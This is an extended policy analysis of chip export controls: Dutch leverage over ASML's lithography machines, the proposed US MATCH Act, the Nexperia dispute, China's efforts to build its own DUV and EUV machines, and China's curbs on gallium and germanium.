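The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, after lobbying by the first Trump administration. Chinese chipmakers continued to buy DUV immersion machines, and Dutch officials complained that American deposition and etching equipment was helping those chipmakers make up for the lack of EUV.

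The American controls of October 2022 covered 11 types of American-made chipmaking equipment, and the Biden administration then urged its allies to match them. Biden raised DUV immersion machines with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, at the White House in January 2023. Later that month Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, reached a deal with the Dutch that neither side published. The table shows what followed.

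| Date | Government | Machines | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Netherlands | DUV immersion, overlay of 1.50 nm or less | Dutch licence needed |
| October 2023 | United States | DUV immersion, overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nm | American licence needed if the buyer makes advanced chips; zero de minimis |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | the same 1.50–2.4 nm range | Dutch licence needed; the American rule no longer applies |
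| December 2024 | United States | ASML machines re-exported from third countries | American control under the foreign direct product rule |

Overlay is the largest error a machine makes in aligning a new pattern with the one below it, so lower is better. It is a sensible threshold for export controls because chipmakers without EUV rely on repeated exposures, which require accurate alignment.

The Dutch rule of September 2024 covered machines that the United States was already restricting, but it moved licensing from the American government to the Dutch one. The Netherlands regained control over its own exports by promising to restrict them as the United States wanted.

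### The case for Dutch leverage

Dylan's study of these negotiations, a preview of a longer paper, appeared in May 2026. Dylan, a Harvard researcher who had led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former officials from both governments who had taken part. Dylan coded their answers, for instance by recording which reasons for American restraint came up at least once in the transcripts. The study is valuable partly because the governments have disclosed so little. When members of the lower house of the Dutch parliament asked in 2024 about contacts with Washington over spare parts for ASML's machines, the minister cited confidentiality and would not describe the talks.

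Some evidence suggests the Dutch had real influence. The October 2022 controls first hit American companies, Lam Research hardest, and addressed the Dutch complaint about American etching and deposition equipment. Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export controls, said allies had wanted the United States to have "skin in the game" and called the controls a "down payment." A former official described the controls to Dylan as a bet that the Dutch would then agree fairly quickly.

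The Dutch also gained time. Their rules came five months after the deal, and in September 2023 the government issued licences that let ASML keep shipping restricted machines to China until January 2024. ASML reportedly shipped 21 DUV machines there in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, and its share of ASML's DUV immersion sales rose from 26% to 45%.

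Even the American zero de minimis rule, which came nine months after the deal, was of some use to The Hague because it let the Dutch tell Beijing that Washington was coercing them. This reduced the risk of Chinese retaliation.

Interviewees credited this influence to ASML's monopoly, to a small but very capable group of Dutch officials who could argue technical points with the Americans, and to close cooperation between the government and the company, which sometimes joined calls together. Rutte's personal attention also helped. A less competent government with the same monopoly might have had less influence.

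### The case against it

Much of this looks weaker on inspection. Washington would not have restricted its own equipment makers unless it expected the controls to slow China's chip industry, so the "down payment" required little that it was not already willing to give up. The two governments had agreed in advance on the timetable for the January 2023 deal, so the Dutch were not using the five months to stall. The later shipments surprised the Americans, who objected as soon as they learned of them. By January 2024 the Dutch had revoked the licences for two of the newest models.

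ASML and the Dutch government were sometimes at odds. Officials had not expected the company to sell so many machines to China, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded its chief executive, Peter Wennink, in November 2023. A government will struggle to use exports as leverage if it doesn't know what its monopolist is shipping.

The interviews also supported the view that the Netherlands would not have acted when it did without American pressure. Dutch policy towards China focused more on reducing dependence on imports than on restricting exports, and the restrictions put a valuable business at risk. In 2024 China accounted for 70% of ASML's DUV immersion sales, and ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers, most of them in the Netherlands or elsewhere in the EU.

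The United States initially held back from using the foreign direct product rule against ASML. One former official said using it would have been very easy, and another called the rule a "pistol on the table." Some former officials explained the restraint by a worry that allies would design American parts out of their products, which would weaken American control in the long run. More often, they cited the Biden administration's commitment to working with allies instead of coercing them. No former American official mentioned the risk of Dutch retaliation.

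The condition for giving in to a threat, C < q × L, shows how this could happen even with a chokepoint as strong as ASML's. The American loss if EUV deliveries stopped (L) was certainly large. But Washington seems to have thought the chance that the Dutch would stop them (q) was close to zero, so the threat gave the Dutch almost no leverage. One interviewee found Dutch retaliation hard to imagine, and another said it would take a tolerance for risk that the Dutch had not shown.

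There is good reason to doubt that the Netherlands would use ASML against the United States. According to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, the United States itself provided only about 16% of ASML's revenue in 2025, because TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix buy so many of the machines behind American AI chips. To punish Washington, the Dutch government would have to cut off factories in Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments have done nothing to it. The United States can also start with a fine, while the only Dutch threat large enough to worry Washington is to stop EUV deliveries, which would wreck ASML.

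### How far to trust the interviews

Dylan doesn't say how many people took part, but the sample was probably small because few officials worked on these talks. The former American officials served under Biden and have some interest in describing their restraint as loyalty to allies rather than fear. Several said they should have moved faster, but they said so after seeing how many machines ASML shipped in 2023, so they may not accurately remember how free they felt to act at the time.

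Officials who did not mention retaliation may still have thought about it, since the coding counted only what people brought up. The Dutch had also made no threat for the Americans to remember. The study is therefore good evidence that ASML by itself did not deter Washington, but weaker evidence about what an open threat would have done.

The dispute also concerned ASML's sales to China, which mattered to the Dutch mainly for commercial reasons. The Netherlands might take a much bigger risk over something it regarded as vital. But that would require an exceptional crisis, and leverage that works only in such a crisis cannot shape everyday AI policy.

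### What the MATCH Act would require

If the Biden administration held back because it valued alliances, ASML should have less protection when Washington values them less. If it held back because it feared losing EUV machines, ASML should have more protection now, since the AI boom has made those machines more valuable. We can compare the two explanations by looking at the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026.

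As introduced, U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) covers every DUV immersion machine, whatever its overlay, and bans sales to any buyer in China except existing fabs owned by foreign companies. It also covers all servicing at plants that belong to, among others, the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and Huawei. Servicing includes repairs, remote diagnosis, software updates and even advice on maintenance. The bill gives allies a deadline:

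| Days after the bill becomes law | What the US government must do |
|---|---|
| 60 | list the machines and Chinese plants covered |
| 90 | brief Congress on its talks with allies |
| 150 | certify that allies have matched the controls, or apply American controls to their machines |
| 240 | the same, if it has used a single 90-day extension |

The act's legal basis would be very broad. It would include the direct product rule and a zero de minimis threshold, and would also cover any foreign product containing chips presumed to have been designed or made with American technology. Almost every modern machine contains such chips, so ASML could not avoid the controls by buying its light sources and sensors elsewhere. An ally that adopted the same controls could get the American ones lifted, as the Dutch did in 2024, but they would be reimposed if it later weakened its own. The act would expire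 after five years.

Five months is not much time, since the Dutch took about that long in 2023 to turn an agreed deal into rules, and this time they object to the demand. CSIS goes further and says that the Netherlands and Japan cannot restrict equipment on their own if it falls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on sensitive exports. That seems too strong, because the Dutch DUV rules of 2023 and 2024 were national measures.

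### The bill's progress

Congress narrowed the bill within weeks. Freifeld reported for Reuters on 16 April that a scaled-back version kept the countrywide restriction on ASML's immersion machines. According to *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* in Tom's Hardware, the amendment dropped a countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools, leaving DUV immersion machines as the only equipment the bill would ban throughout China. This is poor evidence of Dutch influence, since the change helped makers of etching tools but left the main product ASML sells in China subject to the proposed ban.

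The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April. In July it became part of a planned package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill, along with two bills on AI chips, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Jim Banks's office. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to it has a good chance of becoming law.

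Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three bills for the first time on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. By then, negotiators had softened the rules on servicing. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas the original text called for a policy of refusing permission. Both houses still have to pass the final defence bill, and negotiators want to finish before 20 December. If the act became law on 20 December with its deadlines unchanged, the Dutch would have until 19 May 2027 to comply, or until 17 August with the extension.

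### The Dutch refusal

The Dutch government has objected to the bill mainly on principle. In May the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that every country is responsible for its own export controls, an answer recorded in Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026). In June he went to Washington to lobby against the bill and told reporters that export controls work best when countries cooperate out of conviction, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). The visit came days after a report that Lutnick had accused ASML of letting one of its most sophisticated machines reach China, which ASML denied. On the same trip the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to coordinate chip and AI supply chains, as Digital Pakistan reports. The Dutch evidently wanted to resist the bill while staying aligned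 with the United States.

The Dutch government's language hardened in November. The foreign ministry called measures that reach into other countries "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November, trade minister Sjoerdsma told parliament that the bill went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands would "not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He also noted that the United States still lets some advanced AI chips go to China. Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the matter with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Jetten argued that lithography is one of the few technologies for which both the United States and China depend on Europe (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*).

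That reminder is the closest any Dutch leader has come in this dispute to mentioning ASML as leverage. The Dutch are working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill from passing. If it passes, the Netherlands intends to work with the EU to limit its effects, possibly through countermeasures, and to ask Washington not to enforce it, according to a Reuters report relayed in the Global Times article *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026).

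The EU has two laws it could use to respond to American pressure. Its anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023, lets the EU impose tariffs and other restrictions on a country that uses economic pressure to force a change of policy. Its blocking statute forbids European companies to obey the foreign laws it lists. If the EU added the MATCH Act to the list, ASML would have to break either European or American law. Tariffs or limits on American companies in Europe would be a more plausible response, because they would draw on the size of the European market and put less of the burden on ASML.

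European defiance of this kind has worked before. In 1982 President Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk thinks this precedent helps the Dutch less than it might seem to, because Washington has negotiated over chip equipment for years instead of surprising its allies with an order, and because the pipeline mattered to Europe's energy security, while ASML's Chinese sales matter mainly to ASML. The Dutch have also accepted some American control over equipment in third countries since 2024.

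### What ASML and China stand to lose

By most accounts, China provided about a third of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, though CSIS gives 27%. ASML expects the share to fall to about 20% in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full ban on servicing in China would cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

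The estimate probably includes lost machine sales. Servicing and upgrades worldwide made up about 28% of ASML's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so China would have to account for half of that business for its servicing and upgrades alone to reach 14%. ASML could survive the loss either way. Its third-quarter sales were a record €11.7 billion, and its net profit was €5 billion. Demand for AI chips makes the Netherlands look powerful, but it also makes it easier for ASML to give up China, which weakens one of the Dutch arguments against the bill.

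For Chinese chipmakers, servicing matters more than new machines. CXMT and YMTC have bought enough DUV equipment for three years of expansion, according to IO+, but without ASML's maintenance the share of usable chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. Faisal cites an estimate of 343 ASML immersion machines in Chinese plants. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the machines to stop within a year, but doubts that they all would. Many of the engineers who service them are Chinese and could join the chipmakers. Spare parts would be harder to replace, especially the lasers, which wear out.

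China could also retaliate. Its commerce ministry warned in April that it would take "necessary measures" if the bill became law, and new regulations that month combined China's export controls and anti-sanctions rules in one framework. ASML could face legal claims in China if it obeyed the American rules.

### Whether the bill supports the study

So far the dispute fits Dylan's account better than the idea that ASML restrains Washington. The AI industry needs EUV machines more than it did in 2023 and the Dutch are objecting much more loudly, yet the bill has advanced steadily. The softer rule on servicing might be a concession to the Dutch, but American companies also lobbied on the package, and nobody has shown who won the change. Even the softer rule leaves the decision with Washington, which is what the Dutch object to.

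The second Trump administration has shown little of Biden's attachment to alliances, yet it has not used the direct product rule to stop ASML from selling or servicing DUV machines in China. The most likely reason is concern about relations with China, not the Netherlands. ChinaTalk notes that the administration has made no substantial update to chip controls since taking office, and CSIS links its reluctance to its efforts to keep the peace with Beijing. If so, China's leverage over Washington has done more to protect ASML's Chinese business than the Dutch government's has.

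A White House that thinks this way may also enforce the act loosely. Some observers expect it to grant servicing licences freely, because a sharp fall in Chinese chip output would raise prices around the world. CSIS is particularly worried about memory chips, which AI data centres have already made scarce. Washington may therefore agree to the Dutch request not to enforce the law, though mostly for its own reasons.

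ASML's EUV and DUV monopoly has served mainly as an American instrument against China. Although the machines are made in the Netherlands, the United States has had more say than the Dutch government over where they go.

### Nexperia

While American pressure was making it hard for the Dutch to sell to China, China showed that it could hurt them too. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips that typically cost a few cents each and go into most cars. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on an American blacklist. In late September 2025 the United States announced that its restrictions would also cover any company at least half owned by a blacklisted firm, including Nexperia.

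On 30 September the Dutch government used an emergency law from 1952 to give itself the power to block or reverse Nexperia's major decisions. It said it feared that the company's technology and production would leave Europe. CSIS attributes the move partly to American pressure connected with the new rule. On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged about 70% of the company's chips. Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks, and Honda had to shut down production in Mexico.

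The dispute eased mostly because of decisions made outside the Netherlands. Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce at the end of October, Washington postponed its ownership rule, and China began to exempt civilian orders from the export ban. On 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it, the Dutch suspended the order that had provoked China, but a separate court ruling that had suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive stayed in force.

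Chinese chipmakers' dependence on ASML had not deterred the Chinese ban. The Netherlands had barred EUV sales to China since 2019, so it could not threaten to withhold those machines. It could have threatened to stop DUV sales and servicing, but that would have put up to a third of ASML's revenue at risk over a dispute about much cheaper chips. It would also have worked too slowly, because Chinese fabs could have run for months without ASML's engineers, while some car factories had only a few weeks' supply of Nexperia's chips.

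## Attempts to replace ASML's machines

ASML's customers can be pressured only until they can buy a substitute for its machines. Lithography is probably the hardest step in the AI supply chain to replace. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) began work on a domestic DUV machine in 2002 under a state research programme, but in 2026 China still makes all its advanced chips on ASML machines.

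### Printing fine lines with a coarse machine

A DUV immersion machine at its physical limit (k = 0.25) prints lines 36 nanometres wide with gaps of the same width, so the pattern repeats every 72 nanometres. The finest wiring in SMIC's newest process, N+3, repeats every 32.5 nanometres. SMIC gets there by self-aligned quadruple patterning:

1. The lithography machine prints a row of widely spaced lines.
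2. Another tool coats the lines, and an etching tool strips the coating from everywhere except their sides.
3. A second etch removes the original lines but leaves the coating on either side of each. There are now twice as many lines, at half the spacing.
4. The factory repeats steps 2 and 3 on the new lines, which gives four times as many at a quarter of the spacing.
5. Further exposures cut the lines into the separate pieces that the circuit needs.

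A single doubling would reach 36 nanometres at best, which is slightly too coarse for N+3. SMIC also uses two doublings to shape its transistors' fins, starting from a mask with a 128-nanometre spacing and ending at 32. These details come from Huxiu's *SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

Each doubling adds a round of coating and etching, and each cut adds an exposure. If a layer needs one exposure for its lines and two for the cuts, a machine that can expose 330 wafers an hour finishes that layer on only 110. Extra steps also add defects. If each of 100 extra steps ruined 0.2% of the chips, the factory would lose 18% of them (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰). These numbers are illustrative because SMIC does not publish its yields. But SemiAnalysis's microscope images show wiring trenches with sloping walls and unwanted material at the bottom,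 which suggests that the process has little margin for error.

### What SMIC and Huawei make this way

SMIC uses N+3 to make the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro phone. N+3 fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, an improved version of the 7-nanometre process that TSMC introduced in 2018. According to James (2026), in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*, N+3 is still 38% behind Intel's 18A in transistor density, and Intel chose wider wiring spacing for 18A after moving the power supply to the back of the chip. Some headlines said that SMIC had overtaken Intel because 18A's wiring repeats every 36 nanometres, a wider spacing than N+3's.

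The Kirin chip is much further behind in energy efficiency. Its main core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work on 1 watt, or about 5.4 times as much work per unit of energy. Some of that difference comes from Apple's design, but SemiAnalysis blames the lack of EUV for the limits on the Kirin's speed and power use. Similarly inefficient AI accelerators would raise the cost of running models.

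SMIC could in theory reach the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre generation with another round of shrinking, but more layers would need quadruple patterning. Huawei is trying to avoid the problem with LogicFolding, which splits a circuit into parts and stacks them to shorten the wires. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) describes it as a stopgap until China has EUV machines. Huawei's Richard Yu gave no date for those machines.

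### Imported machines and the first Chinese ones

China prepared for tighter controls by buying DUV machines. It imported about 180 between 2021 and 2024, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Production doesn't use up machines as it does gallium, so they can sustain today's output for years if engineers can maintain them, but they can't support much growth. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that Chinese fabs already use independent engineers and grey-market parts to upgrade their older ASML machines.

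In July 2026 a source told Reuters that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun producing immersion DUV machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), which carries the report, says that Aishengna absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the roughly 130 that ASML delivers each year. The first were meant for SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) says that Aishengna has delivered five and that testing has begun.

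The machine reportedly prints 28-nanometre-class chips with single exposures and could reach 7 nanometres with multiple exposures. The Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's earlier version to an ASML model from 2008. Nobody has published its speed or accuracy. Analysts at JP Morgan warned that making a handful of machines is very different from making machines that work reliably over thousands of wafers.

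The machines also depend on foreign parts. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components come from Japan and that delays in getting parts have limited 2026 output to about five machines. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Yuliangsheng machine uses projection lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Chinese firms supply less than 1% of the photoresist for DUV machines. Germany and Japan could therefore still hold up production of a machine that China describes as domestic.

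### The EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had completed an EUV prototype in a secure Shenzhen laboratory early that year. According to TrendForce's summary of the report, the machine generates EUV light but had not made a working chip. Its builders salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others through middlemen. Former ASML engineers work on the project under false names, according to Heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. A source told Reuters the project would have been nearly impossible without them. The prototype had still not exposed a wafer by August 2026, when Tom's Hardware reviewed the programme.

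Mirrors are one of the biggest obstacles because nobody has matched Zeiss's. If each of ten mirrors reflected 65% of the light instead of 70%, less than half as much light would reach the wafer, and the machine would need a source about twice as powerful to work at the same speed. Mirrors with a slightly wrong shape would also blur the pattern, and a more powerful source would not fix that.

Chinese light sources are much weaker than ASML's. ASML's production sources deliver roughly 600 watts, while a group at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a 15-watt source that it says is 90% Chinese-made. Exposure time is inversely proportional to power, so if a 600-watt source exposes a wafer in 15 seconds, a 100-watt source needs 90 seconds and a 15-watt source needs ten minutes. In *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts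 at 15W*, Li (2026) identifies long-term stability as the other main problem with Langdao's device, since a factory has to run its machines almost continuously.

In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, said that a Korean maker of inspection equipment could truthfully announce a similar success, but that this would mean little for commercial production. He added that China had announced a DUV machine a few years earlier, and that he had not yet heard of a factory using it for mass production.

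### When China might have usable EUV machines

Published dates for replacing ASML's machines range from 2028 to 2044, partly because they refer to different achievements. The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* reports UBS's estimate, which the bank based on patents. The date for Langdao comes from the company itself.

| Who | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|
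| Chinese government | prototype makes working chips | 2028 |
| Reuters' sources | prototype makes working chips | 2030 |
| Langdao Silex | light source reaches the market | 2029–2031 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | pre-commercial EUV machine | by 2030 |
| UBS | viable alternative to ASML's EUV machine | after 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | large-scale production of 5-nanometre chips with EUV | 2037–2044 |

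China could make a working chip with its own EUV machine in 2030 and still not reach commercial production until the late 2030s. ASML shipped its first demonstration EUV machines between 2006 and 2008, but TSMC did not use EUV to make 5-nanometre chips until 2020. The AI Futures Project treats the Shenzhen prototype as equivalent to those demonstration machines and adds the same 12 to 14 years to 2025, which gives 2037 to 2039. It also estimates a date by counting from the start of each effort. The Western effort took 23 years, from the founding of the American research consortium in 1997 to 2020. Adding 23 years to 2015, when a Chinese industrial plan made EUV a goal, gives 2038, and adding them to 2021, when the serious work began, gives 2044.

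The method relies on a single precedent, ASML, which had to discover what works. It tried xenon before tin, for instance, a step China can skip. China also has stolen secrets, experienced recruits, a $47.5 billion state fund that is shifting money towards lithography and design software, and AI tools that ASML's engineers lacked. But ASML could rely on Zeiss and Trumpf, which already led the world in their fields, and on TSMC, Intel and Samsung to test its machines. On balance, the base rate seems to overestimate the time China needs by a few years, mostly because AI can now do so much engineering work. The mid-2030s seem a reasonable guess for commercial use, although factory testing will be hard to speed up.

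China should be able to make its own DUV machines sooner than EUV machines. UBS expects it to produce immersion DUV machines in volume within two to five years. The AI Futures Project estimates that China will reach a harder milestone, using these machines at large scale to make 7-nanometre chips, between 2032 and 2038. The earliest of those dates would be 30 years after SMEE, the Chinese lithography company, was founded.

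### American and Japanese alternatives

The United States can buy ASML's machines, so it has less need for a replacement, but a few companies are working on one. xLight, an American company, is developing a particle accelerator that would generate EUV light and send it to ASML machines in the same factory. This could make the machines faster but would do little to reduce dependence on the Netherlands, because their light source already comes from America.

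Substrate, another American start-up, wants to replace the whole machine with one that uses X-rays. X-rays have shorter wavelengths than EUV light, and researchers explored them as an alternative in the 1990s. The AI Futures Project considers Substrate's plan more speculative than xLight's. A group associated with Tsinghua University in China is also pursuing an accelerator-based light source, but it would need a ring 100 to 150 metres around and remains an academic project.

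Canon's nanoimprint machine is closer to use than any of these. It presses a patterned mould into liquid resist and hardens the resist with ultraviolet light, so it needs neither EUV light nor Zeiss's mirrors. Canon put it on sale in October 2023 and says it can form lines 14 nanometres wide, fine enough for 5-nanometre chips. In 2024 it delivered one to a research consortium in Texas. But these steps don't show that chipmakers can produce advanced processors with it. The mould touches the wafer, so a speck of dust can damage the mould, which then prints the same defect on later chips. Aligning one layer with the next is also difficult. Memory chips are the more likely first use, because they contain spare cells that can replace faulty ones. If Canon succeeded, American chipmakers would depend on Japan instead of the Netherlands, or could play one supplier off against the other.

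None of these projects would help much if EUV deliveries stopped in the next few years. American chipmakers would have to keep their existing machines running and would face the same problem as SMIC when they wanted to expand.

### Whether export controls speed up replacement

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). ASML has an interest in making this claim because it would lose sales under the act. But Pham and Scholten rely on the same claim to argue against broad controls. ORF Middle East, a think tank, cites the EUV prototype as evidence that controls can accelerate self-reliance.

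The prototype is weak evidence for this, because China wanted such a machine before anyone denied it one. After the 2002 programme failed to produce a DUV machine, the government started another in 2008 and made EUV a national goal in 2015. The Netherlands did not block EUV sales until 2019.

The controls changed how Chinese companies behaved. Chinese fabs had previously shown little interest in domestic lithography. SMEE built a 90-nanometre machine in 2011 but sold almost none, because ASML's machines gave fabs higher yields and more output. After losing access to TSMC in September 2020, Huawei began supporting domestic equipment makers. Two of the firms now central to the lithography effort, SiCarrier and Yuliangsheng, date from 2021 and 2022. Across all types of chipmaking equipment, the domestic share of Chinese purchases rose from about 10% to 35% in the three years to 2025. The controls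 seem to have given Chinese toolmakers customers willing to test their products, which subsidies alone had not done.

The controls also slow China down by denying it parts and restricting the etching and measuring tools that a fab needs to test a new lithography machine. Ahn suspects that China publicises its prototypes partly to persuade Washington that restrictions are pointless and should end. If so, Beijing presumably thinks the controls do China more harm than good.

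Even if the controls lead China to build its own EUV machine sooner, they may serve their purpose. Suppose China would have had a commercial machine in 2042 without the controls and will have one in 2037 with them. China would get its own machine five years earlier, but would have been unable to buy ASML's for 18 years. That could be a good result for Washington if the lead in AI is decided during those 18 years. It would be worse for the Dutch, because their hold over China would end five years earlier.

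Chinese industry observers cited in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), a Chinese state media report, say the move to domestic chips is irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. This conflicts with ASML's claim. If the same is true of machines, the MATCH Act can't speed up the move to domestic ones very much.

One way to test the two claims is to compare machines that the controls cover with machines that they don't:

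effect of controls = change in domestic share for restricted machines − change for unrestricted machines

Current market shares are not enough to determine how export controls affect China's use of domestic equipment. Chinese firms supply more than 40% of the country's etching and deposition equipment, 25% of its measuring equipment and 18% of its lithography equipment, but these types of equipment differ both in how hard they are to make and in how tightly other countries restrict them. Since the end of 2025, China has also required fabs to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers, which raises the domestic share regardless of US policy.

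The MATCH Act would provide a better test, because it would ban immersion DUV machines throughout China but leave many older, dry ones on sale. If Chinese fabs then ordered many more domestic immersion machines but no more domestic dry ones, the controls would be the likely cause. The effect might take a year or two to appear, since fabs would probably stockpile ASML's machines before the ban. Relaxing the controls would be just as informative. If SMIC could buy any of ASML's DUV machines and still chose Aishengna's, that would be strong evidence that China no longer needs American pressure to replace ASML's machines.

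## China's curbs on gallium and germanium

While Chinese engineers were trying to replace ASML's machines, Beijing retaliated against the countries that had restricted their export. In 2023 it began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium, two metals that electronics makers need in small amounts, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States. These curbs were China's first attempt to use minerals against American chip controls.

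### What the metals do in a data centre

Chipmakers use gallium compounds for tasks that silicon does badly. Gallium arsenide, made with arsenic, handles radio signals well and emits light, which silicon hardly does. Manufacturers use it in phone amplifiers, satellite links and small lasers. Gallium nitride, made with nitrogen, tolerates high voltages and switches quickly, so it is used in power converters and military radar. S&P Global's *Gallium Market Report* (2026) puts world demand at about 1,000 tonnes in 2025, with 61% going into semiconductors and 36% into rare-earth magnets, where gallium improves heat resistance.

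Germanium lets infrared light through, so it is the standard material for thermal camera lenses. Makers of optical fibre add germanium dioxide to the glass core to raise its refractive index, which keeps light from leaking out. Fibre accounted for about 40% of the 343 tonnes of germanium used worldwide in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Germanium Market Report* (2026). Most of the rest went into infrared optics, satellite solar cells and electronics.

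An AI data centre contains both metals, but mostly outside its processors:

| Part | Gallium | Germanium | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI processors | none | very thin silicon-germanium layers | none that is quick |
| Memory | none | traces at most | not needed |
| Power supplies | gallium nitride transistors in some | none | silicon or silicon carbide |
| Short optical links | gallium arsenide lasers in many | detectors in some | indium phosphide lasers, or copper cable over a few metres |
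| Optical fibre | none | dioxide in the core | hard to replace |
| Fans and disk drives | some magnets | none | magnets without gallium |

A gallium shortage would therefore affect a data centre's power supplies and optical links, but TSMC could go on making AI processors. Those processors need only tiny amounts of germanium. A layer of pure germanium 50 nanometres thick across a whole 300-millimetre wafer would weigh about 19 milligrams. TSMC makes roughly 390,000 leading-edge wafers a month, which would need less than a tonne of germanium a year even if factories wasted nine-tenths of what they bought.

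### A monopoly built at the refinery

Gallium is produced only as a by-product, mostly from bauxite, the ore of aluminium, which contains about 50 grams of it per tonne. An alumina refinery dissolves the bauxite in hot caustic soda, and some of the gallium dissolves too. Refineries that recover the gallium pass the liquid through a resin that captures it. Producers also recover a little gallium from zinc-smelting waste. Germanium comes mainly from that same waste and from the ash of certain coals.

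China isn't unusually rich in gallium. The US Geological Survey's (USGS) annual summary, *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), reports that the world's bauxite contains more than a million tonnes of it, over a thousand years' supply at the present rate. Most bauxite refineries don't recover it. S&P Global estimates that if every suitable refinery outside China did, they could produce more than three times current world output.

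The United States stopped producing gallium in 1987, Kazakhstan in 2013, Hungary in 2015 and Germany in 2016. In *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, Hart and Funaiole attribute China's dominance largely to years of industrial policy that pushed competitors out of the market. China can make 1,600 tonnes a year but made only about 900 in 2025, so it could use its idle capacity to undercut a new producer.

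China has a weaker hold on germanium than on gallium. It makes 91% of the primary germanium metal, but Belgium also produces some, Canada supplies germanium dioxide, and several countries recycle germanium from lenses and fibre waste.

### Licences, a ban and a partial suspension

In March 2023 Japan followed the United States by announcing limits on 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands published its DUV rules on 30 June. On 3 July China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. China cited national security, but a law firm's note from that week, Winston & Strawn's *China Places Export Controls on Raw Materials Used in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2023), describes the announcement as an apparent response to the chip controls.

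Each exporter had to tell the government who would use the metal and for what. Sinolytics' *China's gallium exports* reports that shipments to Germany, Japan and South Korea resumed within two or three months. Direct shipments to the United States, which had always been small, fell to zero and stayed there. For American buyers, the licensing requirement amounted to a ban more than a year before China declared one.

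On 2 December 2024 the Biden administration announced another round of controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. China answered the next day, so its officials had almost certainly drafted the reply in advance. The order, MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), has two clauses:

1. Nobody may export dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses, to American military users or for military purposes.
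2. "In principle", nobody may export gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials to the United States at all, and graphite exports face stricter checks.

A further sentence makes anyone in any country liable for passing such goods of Chinese origin to an American buyer. Thomson Reuters notes that earlier Chinese export rules had no such broad ban on re-export. The ban resembles American controls on foreign-made machines, which also apply worldwide.

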